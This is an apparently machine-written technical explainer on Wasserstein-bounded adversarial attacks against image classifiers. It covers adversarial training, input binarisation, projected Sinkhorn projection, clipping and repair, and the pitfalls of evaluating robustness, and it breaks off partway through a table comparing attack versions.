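# Do Wasserstein-bounded adversarial attacks defeat adversarial training and input binarisation?

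## What the question asks: adversarial examples, defences and the Wasserstein distance

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered within a stated limit so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The attacker takes an image that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier gives the altered copy a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. One of its figures has a column of slightly altered photographs, all of which the image classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a small, well-crafted change to a real input, after which the two pictures may look identical.

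Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors, so a classifier that tolerates noise can still fail against an attacker. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about sixteen times smaller, which they found by optimisation, brought its accuracy to 0%.

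Most experiments on this question use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with three colour channels.

Any statement about attacks or defences needs a threat model, which specifies exactly which altered inputs the attacker may use and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal here is any wrong label. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and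 training algorithm and can send it queries.

Wasserstein attacks differ from the usual practice in the capability they give the attacker. Most work limits the attacker by a vector norm, written ℓp. The most common choice is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel by up to 0.1, independently of its neighbours. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) object in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that these limits treat pixels independently, whereas blurring, distortion and small shifts all change neighbouring pixels together.

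*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) therefore proposed another limit, on the amount of brightness an attacker moves between pixels multiplied by the distance it moves. The attack worked well against undefended classifiers, but how well it works against defended ones is an open question.

### Attacking by steps, defending by training

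The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two operations. Write x for the original image and B(x, ε) for the set of images that the attacker may use. Then

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{(t)} + \text{step}\big).$$

The step changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from the true label. The gradient of the loss gives this direction. In the ℓ∞ version, every pixel moves by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. The projection then replaces the result with the nearest image inside the allowed set. This is trivial for ℓ∞. If a pixel began at 0.50, the limit is 0.10 and the step has taken the pixel to 0.63, the projection puts it back to 0.60. For a Wasserstein limit, finding the nearest allowed image is itself an optimisation problem, and attackers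 have mostly solved it approximately.

The same procedure supplies a defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack produces during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

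θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the true label and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed version of each image that gives the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep that loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each training image and updates the network on the result. If the loss at the inner maximum were near zero, no allowed alteration of the training images could fool the network.

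PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, because a neural network's loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find inputs with a much higher loss. This is decent evidence for ℓ∞ balls, where projection is exact and takes almost no computation. It does not carry over to a Wasserstein ball, which has a different shape and for which the attacker may be using a crude projection.

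Researchers report the results of such tests as adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a given attack. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks in their tests. Each figure is specific to one network and one attack, but people often forget that it depends on the attack.

### Distance as the cost of moving brightness

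The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least cost of moving the pixel mass (the brightness) of one so as to make the other. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, define it for two images x and z with the same total brightness:

$$W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j.$$

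The table Π is the transport plan, and its entry Π_ij is the amount of mass moved from pixel i to pixel j. C_ij is the cost per unit of mass moved, here the distance between the two pixels. The plan's row totals must match the original image, and its column totals must match the altered one. No plan can satisfy both conditions unless the two images have the same total mass.

The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear programme, and *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) presents it as one. A full plan for an MNIST image has 784 × 784 entries, about 615,000, and Wu and colleagues count billions for ImageNet photographs, which are larger.

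A plan may also split the mass of one pixel among several destinations. An older formulation of the transport problem requires all the mass at a point to go to a single place. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that this makes a poor distance because it can be infinite and can differ depending on which image is the starting point. For example, one white pixel can never become two grey ones if its mass has to stay together. Allowing mass to split fixes both problems.

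Three pixels in a row are enough for a worked case. Take the image (0.5, 0.5, 0) and turn it into (0, 0.5, 0.5). One plan shifts everything one place to the right:

| From / to | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Multiplying each amount moved by its distance and adding the results gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. Another plan leaves the middle pixel alone and moves 0.5 from pixel 1 to pixel 3, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. No plan gives a smaller total, because the average position of the brightness has to go from 1.5 to 2.5, and moving an amount m over a distance d shifts that average by at most m × d. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1.0.

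The attacker can choose any image within Wasserstein distance ε of the original. This set of images is the Wasserstein ball, and ε is its radius. Wong and colleagues explain a radius of 0.1 as moving 10% of the image's mass by one pixel. Moving 5% by two pixels gives the same distance. If an image's pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move the equivalent of ten fully white pixels by one place. In the three-pixel case, it allows a tenth of the full change, such as from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.45, 0.5, 0.05).

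This budget ranks alterations very differently from ℓ∞. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, because the mass moves only one pixel, but a large change in ℓ∞, because pixels go from one extreme to the other. Making every pixel greyer is a small change in ℓ∞ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass has to move halfway across the image.

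Suppose a row of six pixels has three white pixels on the left, each with a third of the mass, and three black pixels on the right. Shifting the white block one place to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.0, and the largest change to a pixel is 1/3. Spreading the mass evenly over the row gives a larger distance, 1.5, because half the mass moves three places, but the largest change to a pixel is only 1/6. The gap between the two distances widens as the row gets longer. On a row of 28 pixels, the width of an MNIST image, with the left half white, the distance is still 1.0 for the shift but 7.0 for the even spread.

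Neither kind of limit, then, contains the other at comparable sizes, and protection against one need not give protection against the other. (The limit here applies to each image separately. Some later work, such as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), lets the attacker spread one budget over a whole test set.)

### Three claims in one phrase

"Wasserstein attacks remain effective against defended classifiers" combines three claims that need different evidence. Each must specify a radius, because with a large enough one an attacker can turn any digit into any other. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that accuracy at high distortion falls to the level of guessing, about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack that never reduces accuracy that far probably has a fault. Wong and colleagues fooled an undefended MNIST classifier half the time at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a radius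 of 0.1 was enough to reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

Input binarisation sets each pixel to 0 or 1 by a threshold before classification. On MNIST, this can remove small perturbations. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, a threshold of 0.5 returns both values to 0. To show that Wasserstein attacks defeat this defence, an attacker has to produce images inside a stated Wasserstein ball that the classifier gets wrong after thresholding. The radius should also be close to the one that defeats the same network without the threshold, since needing a much larger radius would mean that binarisation gives some protection. A proof that no image in the ball changes the label would refute the claim. It would be weaker evidence against the claim if the binarised network stayed accurate under attacks designed to get around the threshold, at radii where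 the plain network fails. The failure of an unmodified gradient attack is very weak evidence, because the threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives the attacker no direction to follow.

*Against models trained on ℓp attacks.* People who train a network against small, independent pixel changes are not claiming that it resists attacks that move brightness between pixels. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defence. A successful Wasserstein attack would show that the protection is narrow. Measuring that success requires comparing the network's accuracy under attack with its accuracy on unaltered images and with an undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. A trained network whose accuracy starts low and falls little has resisted the attack, even if its final accuracy is poor.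 The claim that Wasserstein attacks defeat adversarial training would be doubtful if the loss of accuracy stayed small under strong attacks at every radius where people would still recognise the image, and a proof that it stays small at all those radii would refute the claim.

A successful attack on a model trained on Wasserstein attacks would be the most damaging result, because the attacker stays within the limit the defence was designed for. Confirming that such a model is defeated requires an attack that pushes accuracy far below the reported figure at the same radius. Refuting the claim outright requires a certified radius, within which a proof shows that no attack can change the prediction. Testing only with the attack used in training is not enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that adversarial training can overfit to that attack, in which case the test overestimates robustness.

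### Why a failed attack proves little

True robustness is a statement about every image in the ball. A test image counts as robust if the classifier gets all of its allowed alterations right, so a single wrong one settles the matter against it. An attack tries only some of them. If A(x) is the image that an attack returns, and it lies in the ball, then

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{share of test images with } f(A(x)) = y,$$

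where f is the classifier. Adversarial accuracy is thus a ceiling. A better attack can lower the ceiling and no attack can raise it. Certificates supply a floor, and the truth lies somewhere between the two.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. A high score against an attack can mean that adversarial examples are rare, or that they are plentiful and the attack cannot find them. A common cause of obscurity is gradient masking, where a defence hides the useful gradient, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

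They then tested several published defences with attacks that need no gradients. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of an ImageNet defence that removes noise before classification fell from 75% to 0%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed at about 47%. Surviving determined and varied attacks is therefore some evidence of robustness, but not proof.

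Weak Wasserstein attacks can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.005 and measured 65.6% accuracy under a tuned version of the 2019 attack, but 3.4% under their own. Hu and colleagues found the same with a network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks. At one fixed radius on MNIST, its accuracy was 91% under the original attack and 8% under a stronger one.

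A successful attack, by contrast, shows that the model is vulnerable regardless of the attacker's skill, provided the altered image lies inside the ball. For ℓ∞ you can check this by subtracting one image from the other, but for a Wasserstein limit you have to find a transport plan within the limit or show that none exists.

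## Which altered images count as within the budget

The Wasserstein ball that Wong and colleagues defined in 2019 lacked a condition limiting changes in total brightness. A transport plan needs images with equal totals, so they first divided each image by its total. This makes any two images comparable, but the distance no longer depends on brightness. For example, halving every pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives (0.25, 0.25, 0). Both images are (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the division, so the distance between them is zero.

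Hu and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no gradients. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30 and ran the network that Wong and colleagues had trained against Wasserstein attacks, which misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. I would not read much into the 86%, because dividing by 30 takes a white pixel from 255 to about 8, and people would struggle to read such a digit too. The problem is that a definition meant to capture small changes put every dimmed image at distance 0 from its original. The published 2019 results do not depend on this gap, because the attack used to produce them rescaled every altered image to the original's total pixel value and so never dimmed any.

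The corrected ball adds the missing condition and states the pixel range explicitly:

$$B(x,\epsilon) = \Big\{x' : W(x,x') \le \epsilon,\quad \sum_i x'_i = \sum_i x_i,\quad 0 \le x'_i \le 1\Big\}.$$

The half-brightness copy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is now outside the ball at every radius.

Taken literally, the formulas still leave a small gap for colour images. Hu and colleagues divide each colour channel by its own total and add up the three distances, but they require equal mass only for the image as a whole. An attacker could therefore scale the red channel down and the blue channel up by the same total amount, and the distance would again be zero. Hu and colleagues' attack does not appear to exploit this, since it moves mass only within a channel. Requiring equal mass in each channel would rule this out.

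Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* handles unequal totals differently. It uses unbalanced optimal transport, which lets the totals differ but penalises the difference, so dimming an image counts towards the distance. The resulting ball contains different images, so its radius is not comparable with the radii below.

### Clipping and repair

Attack steps often push pixel values above 1 or below 0, and attackers usually clip them back into range. Clipping cannot make an image exceed an ℓp limit it already met, because the original values are within the range and clipping only moves pixels closer to them. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and an attack raises a pixel from 0.95 to 1.05. Clipping it to 1.00 reduces the change from 0.10 to 0.05.

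A Wasserstein limit has no such guarantee. Clipping a pixel from 1.2 to 1.0 destroys 0.2 units of mass, and Wu and colleagues point out that the distance to the original is then undefined. Dividing both images by their totals makes it defined again, but the result can be larger than before. A row of ten pixels, with the first, second and tenth white, is enough to see why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixels 3–9 | Pixel 10 | Total | Distance from original |
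|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| After the attack | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.067 |
| After clipping | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.238 |

The attack moved 0.2 units by one pixel, out of a total of 3.0. The attack and the clipping both leave pixel 10 unchanged, but clipping reduces the total, so pixel 10 holds a larger share of it. The Wasserstein distance counts this larger share as mass moved across the whole row, so it more than triples.

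This hardly mattered for the 2019 attack. According to Hu and colleagues, its images often used less than half of the budget, and clipping rarely pushed them outside the ball. Their own attack reaches the boundary. When they combined it with the old projection and clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, and some by more than 200%, so accuracy reported at radius 0.10 would really have been accuracy at about 0.15 on average. They therefore built the pixel range into the projection and stopped it only when the excess was below 1% of the radius and the total mass was within 1% of the original.

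Wu and colleagues instead let their attacks ignore the upper limit on pixel values, then repair the images in a separate step at the end. To check whether this repair was needed, they computed exact distances with a linear-programming solver for the first 100 MNIST test images at radius 0.5. Without repair, the images from their strongest attack had an average distance of 0.493, almost the full budget. But the brightest pixel had a value of 4.1, about four times the value of white, and in the worst image 15.8% of the mass lay above the limit. The 2019 attack used only 0.110 of its 0.5 budget and still produced pixels as bright as 1.47.

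The repair looks for the valid transport plan closest to the one that the attack produced. If G is the attack's plan and Π the repaired one, it solves

$$\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le \epsilon\sum_i x_i.$$

The second constraint, which is new, caps the mass that any pixel may receive. The solver puts one penalty on transport cost and another on each overfull pixel, and alternates between adjusting the two kinds. After a few hundred rounds, the pixel values are in range to about three decimal places. The average distance in the MNIST check was then 0.445.

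Repair makes the attack weaker, sometimes by a lot. These are the accuracies of undefended networks under the strongest attack that Wu and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 42.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
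| ImageNet (100 photographs) | 0.005 | 0.0% | 7.0% |

MNIST is affected most at small radii because its digits consist largely of white pixels, which cannot hold more mass. Only the right-hand column gives a valid upper bound on robustness, since the other column counts images that the attacker is not allowed to use. The comparison with the 2019 attack, if anything, favours the older method. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to repair its images, so they let it break the pixel limit, but it was still much weaker.

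Accuracy measured after repair is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though, and it can be a loose one. The repair finds a valid image near an invalid one, but another valid image might fool the classifier better. On the MNIST network trained by Wong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack with repair gave an accuracy of 4.8% at radius 0.1 and 39.6% at radius 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the successful images from radius 0.1 already show that robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is at most 4.8%. Wu and colleagues' PGD attack, also with repair, gave 1.1% and 0.6% at the same two radii.

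### Converting the radii

Wong et al. and Wu et al. use the same unit for the radius, but Hu et al. multiply it by the number of pixels before reporting it. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the radii of 100, 200 and 500 in Hu et al. are about 0.13, 0.26 and 0.64 in the other papers' unit. The gap between 91% and 8% quoted earlier comes from the column for 200.

CIFAR-10 is less simple, because a colour image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixel positions but 3,072 pixel values, and the choice between them changes every converted radius by a factor of three. The default settings in *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, the script that Hu and colleagues released for attacking CIFAR-10 networks, suggest that the multiplier is 3,072. The script starts at radius 0.001 and raises it by 0.001 at each of 400 steps, so it never goes much beyond 0.4. Multiplying that by 3,072 gives a maximum of about 1,230, which covers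 the whole table. Multiplying by 1,024 gives about 410, so the published accuracies at 500 and 1,000 would have to be identical, but under the older attack accuracy falls from 80% to 77% between the two.

A sample progress line in the code's documentation is also consistent with 3,072 values. Hu and colleagues show a run with 59.8% of images still correct at radius 0.005. With 3,072 values, that radius becomes about 15, and 59.8% falls between the 68% at 10 and 58% at 20 in their CIFAR-10 table. With 1,024, it becomes about 5, where the table has 76%. The documentation does not identify the dataset for that line, and the larger argument depends on the published table having used the default settings, so 3,072 is well supported but unconfirmed.

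| Radius as Hu and colleagues report it | MNIST (÷ 784) | CIFAR-10 (÷ 3,072, likely) | CIFAR-10 (÷ 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.065 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The two papers' distances may differ by a second factor of three because of how they treat colour channels. If 10% of the mass in every channel moves by one pixel, the distance is 0.1 under the definition that Wu and colleagues use, but 0.3 under the formula from Hu and colleagues, which adds up three separately normalised channels. If Hu and colleagues' code follows their formula, their CIFAR-10 radii are a further three times smaller in Wu and colleagues' units. I would not rely on any CIFAR-10 comparison between the two papers that a factor of three could overturn. MNIST is unaffected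 because its images have a single channel.

### What a radius looks like, and when the label changes

To give the numbers some meaning, Hu and colleagues measured how far ordinary image changes move the average test image. These distances are plain radii, with no multiplication by pixel count:

| Change | Size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 5% of width | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
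| | 20% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Rotation | 5° | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| | 10° | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | 20° | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 3-pixel kernel | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | 5-pixel kernel | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| | 7-pixel kernel | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The Wasserstein distances grow roughly in proportion to the size of the change, but straight-line pixel distance (ℓ2) grows more slowly. For an MNIST digit, ℓ2 rises from 5.2 at a 5% shift to only 10.3 at a 20% shift, because moving the strokes further adds little once they no longer overlap their original positions.

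The table's MNIST entries for shifted images are all about three quarters of the full shift. Shifting a whole image by d pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly d, so a 5% shift of a 28-pixel-wide image should give 1.4, but the table lists 1.0. Random horizontal and vertical shifts of up to the stated size would average about three quarters of that size, so the code probably applied these, although the paper calls the changes fixed.

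By this measure, the attack radii are small. A 5% shift of a CIFAR-10 photograph has a distance of 1.0, and Hu and colleagues found that an undefended network still classified 94.5% of the shifted images correctly. The attack that reduced accuracy to 3.4% had a radius of 0.005, a two-hundredth of that distance. The channel averages in *attack_cifar_baseline.py* imply a total brightness of about 1,450 for a typical photograph, so this attacker could move about seven units of brightness by one pixel. On MNIST, the undefended network likewise kept 97.8% accuracy after a 5% shift, at distance 1.0, but fell to 0% under an attack with a radius of 0.5. A network can therefore classify one particular image at distance 1.0 correctly and still fail on many others that are much closer.

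At larger radii, the altered image may no longer show what the original did. The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the true label has stayed the same, but the formula for the ball does not ensure this.

A rough calculation suggests that a radius of 1 is already too large on MNIST. Take a digit whose pixel values add up to 100. A bar five pixels long and two pixels thick needs ten units of white, a tenth of the total. The attacker can get this by dimming every stroke by 10%, and if the mass travels ten pixels on average, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Such a bar could plausibly turn a 4 into a 9 by closing its open top. The strokes beside the gap are nearer than ten pixels, so some untidy 4s might need a radius of only 0.5. At radius 0.1 the attacker has a tenth of the budget available at radius 1, which seems too little to turn one legible digit into another.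 The seven units in a CIFAR-10 photograph are even less of a concern.

These are estimates, because there seems to be no published experiment in which people label Wasserstein-perturbed digits at increasing radii, though one would take little effort to run. Until someone runs one, failures on MNIST at 0.1 to 0.3 are good evidence against a classifier, failures around 0.5 are somewhat weaker evidence, and low accuracy at 1 or above may partly reflect images that no longer show the original digit. Even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on those images, because the test counts any change of prediction as an error.

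If the objection is right, it also limits what a Wasserstein defence could achieve. Hu and colleagues found that training on Wasserstein attacks rarely helped against shifts, rotations and blurs, though they expect a defence with a large enough radius to help. Covering every 10% shift of an MNIST digit would take a radius of more than 2. But if a ball of radius 1 around a 4 already contains 9s, no classifier can be correct throughout a ball twice that size while giving every image in it the same label. Their training used radii that grew from 0.1 to 10. At 10, an attacker can move all the mass in the image by ten pixels, which is enough to redraw most digits.

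Their other suggestion looks more promising to me. In a natural change, neighbouring pixels move in similar ways, so the threat model could also limit how much the movements differ from each other. Writing i and j for pixel positions, and scaling the plan Π to a total of 1, the quantity to limit would be

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|j-i\|^2 \;-\; \Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(j-i)\Big\|^2,$$

the variance of the movements. A uniform shift has a variance of 0, however far the image moves. Moving a tenth of the mass ten pixels in one direction and leaving the rest in place gives 0.1 × 100 − 1² = 9. A limit on variance would thus admit long shifts and exclude the new bar on the 4, although it would still charge for blurs, which spread mass in every direction. The difficulty is computational. The constraint is not convex, so Hu and colleagues could not easily add it to their projection, and they left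 the idea untested.

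## How the attacks are computed and how strong each one is

After every gradient step, an attacker must return the image to the Wasserstein ball, and the main published attacks differ mostly in how they do this. Wong and colleagues solved a smoothed version of the projection onto the ball. Hu and colleagues kept the smoothing but added the valid pixel range as a constraint and used different gradient steps. Wu and colleagues optimised the transport plan directly instead of projecting images.

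### Projected Sinkhorn, the 2019 attack

Let x be the original image and w the image after a gradient step, both divided by the original's total brightness. The projection looks for the allowed image z nearest to w, together with a plan Π that turns x into z:

$$\min_{z,\;\Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\sum_j (w_j-z_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon.$$

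A standard solver could handle this, but an MNIST plan has about 615,000 unknowns and an attack may need hundreds of projections per image. Wong and colleagues therefore added a smoothing term to the quantity being minimised:

$$\tfrac12\sum_j (w_j-z_j)^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}.$$

The new term is lowest when each pixel spreads its mass evenly over many destinations. The experiments use a γ of 1/1000 on MNIST and 1/3000 on CIFAR-10.

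The benefit of the smoothing is that the solution now has a known form. It needs one multiplier α for each original pixel, one multiplier β for each altered pixel and a single multiplier ψ for the budget:

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j.$$

You can think of ψ as a price on distance, because raising it reduces the mass that the plan sends far away. An MNIST projection now has 784 + 784 + 1 = 1,569 unknowns. The right values are those that maximise the dual function

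$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi)=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i+\sum_j\beta_j w_j-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2-\psi\epsilon-\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}.$$

The algorithm updates the three kinds of multiplier in turn. The α update makes each row of the plan add up to the original pixel:

$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1+\beta_j}.$$

(The main text of the paper leaves out the log x_i, but its pseudocode includes it.) The β update makes each column add up to the projected pixel:

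$$\beta_j=\frac{w_j}{\gamma}-W\!\left(\frac1\gamma\,e^{w_j/\gamma}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\right).$$

W is the Lambert function, the inverse of t·eᵗ. There is no closed formula for ψ, so the algorithm takes a Newton step of size t:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+t\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}.$$

If the plan exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises ψ, the penalty on distance. If the plan is under the budget, the algorithm lowers ψ, halving t as often as necessary to keep ψ from going negative. Rescaling rows and columns in turn is an older method called Sinkhorn iteration, so the 2019 paper calls its version "projected Sinkhorn".

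Each cycle of updates still involves every entry of the plan, so the computation per cycle grows with n², where n is the number of pixels. Wong and colleagues reduced this to nk² by letting mass move only within a k × k square around its starting pixel. With 5 × 5 squares, an MNIST plan has 19,600 entries, about a thirtieth of the full number. On CIFAR-10, the updates converged in 30 to 40 cycles of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images, so a whole projection took less than a second.

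The local limit can only weaken the attack, because it removes options. At 5 × 5 it seems to weaken it little, since 7 × 7 squares gave much the same results. With 3 × 3 squares, an undefended MNIST network still classified 2.8% of images correctly at radius 1.83, while larger squares reduced its accuracy to zero.

The test in the 2019 paper increased the attack radius for each image until the attack fooled the classifier or reached a step limit. On MNIST, the radius began at 0.3 and grew by a factor of 1.1 every 10 steps, with a limit of 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, it began at 0.001 and grew by a factor of 1.17, with a limit of 400 steps. One run gives the radius at which the classifier fails on each image, and therefore the accuracy at every radius. However, the attack takes only a few steps at each radius, so if an image needs more, the recorded radius is too large.

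The attack still fooled the undefended networks on half of MNIST images at radius 0.5 and 94% at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, it fooled them on 25% of images at radius 0.01 and 97% at radius 0.1.

### Why the projection fell short

Wong and colleagues knew that their projection was approximate, but argued that this affects only which allowed image it returns, since every solution of the smoothed problem still lies within the budget. They are right, so smoothing cannot make an attack appear to succeed by exceeding the budget. But it can make an attack miss an adversarial image within the budget, if the projection returns an image much closer to the original than it needs to.

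Wu (2020), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a thesis that extends the work of Wu and colleagues, gives a direct test of this. It takes two random images of 400 pixels at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projects one onto balls around the other. For a ball of radius 0.5, the result should land on the boundary, at distance 0.5. For a ball of radius 1.0, the point is already inside and should stay where it is. A linear-programming solver then measures where each projection really landed:

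| Smoothing γ | Radius 0.5: distance reached | Cycles | Radius 1.0: distance reached | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 0.0002 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 0.0001 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 0.00005 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |
| Correct answer | 0.500 | | 0.797 | |

The right-hand half of the table shows the more serious problem. A projection should never move a point that is already allowed, but at γ = 0.001 this one cut the point's distance from the centre by more than half. Less smoothing reduces the error but takes more cycles, and with too little smoothing the arithmetic fails.

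This is because a plan can use its budget without changing the image. If two neighbouring pixels are equally bright and each sends 0.1 units of mass to the other, the plan uses 0.2 units of its budget but the image is unchanged. The smoothing term favours such exchanges because they spread mass over more destinations, so a smoothed plan can use up its budget while the image hardly changes.

A rough calculation suggests how large the effect was on MNIST. In a digit made of 100 white pixels, each pixel holds 0.01 of the total mass. The 2019 attack changed every pixel by 0.1 in brightness at each step, which is 0.001 of this digit's mass. If the projection undid the entire step, the squared-distance term would be ½ × 784 × 0.001², or about 0.0004. Blurring the digit as far as a budget of 0.5 allows would lower the smoothing term by about 0.0016 at γ = 0.001. The outcome therefore depends more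 on the blur than on the attack's intended step.

The problem is worse for larger images. Wu and colleagues show that, for an evenly grey image, the smoothing term is proportional to the logarithm of the number of pixels, while the squared distance can be close to zero. On ImageNet photographs, they needed a γ of about 1/200,000 to make this attack as strong as possible.

They also saw the inward pull in real attacks. With steps of 0.01 or less, each projection brought the image back towards the original, and accuracy barely fell however long the attack ran. Steps of 0.1 or 1.0 made progress, but the loss fluctuated and never rose as high as under their own attacks. This also explains why the 2019 attack used only 0.110 of a 0.5 budget on MNIST.

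The 2019 paper contained a hint of the problem. Wong and colleagues tried five values of γ between 1 and 0.001. At 1 and 0.1, and almost always at 0.01, the blurring was so severe that the attack found no adversarial examples. The radius the attack needed kept falling as γ fell. They used the smallest of the five values on MNIST.

### Larger steps that follow the size of the gradient

Hu and colleagues changed both the projection and the step. They added the requirement that no projected pixel exceed r, the value of a white pixel after normalisation, which is 1 divided by the image's total brightness. This brings in one more multiplier per pixel:

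$$\phi_j=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{w_j-r}{\gamma}-\beta_j\Big),\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma(\beta_j+\phi_j).$$

If the limit does not bind, φ_j is zero and the formula for z_j is the same as before. If it binds, substituting φ_j into the second formula gives z_j = r, so the pixel is exactly white. The only change to the β update is that w_j/γ becomes w_j/γ − φ_j in both places.

The extra constraint made the attack slower and slightly weaker. Hu and colleagues measured the average radius needed to fool an undefended MNIST network on the whole test set:

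| Version of the attack | Average radius | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | 0.443 | 34 minutes |
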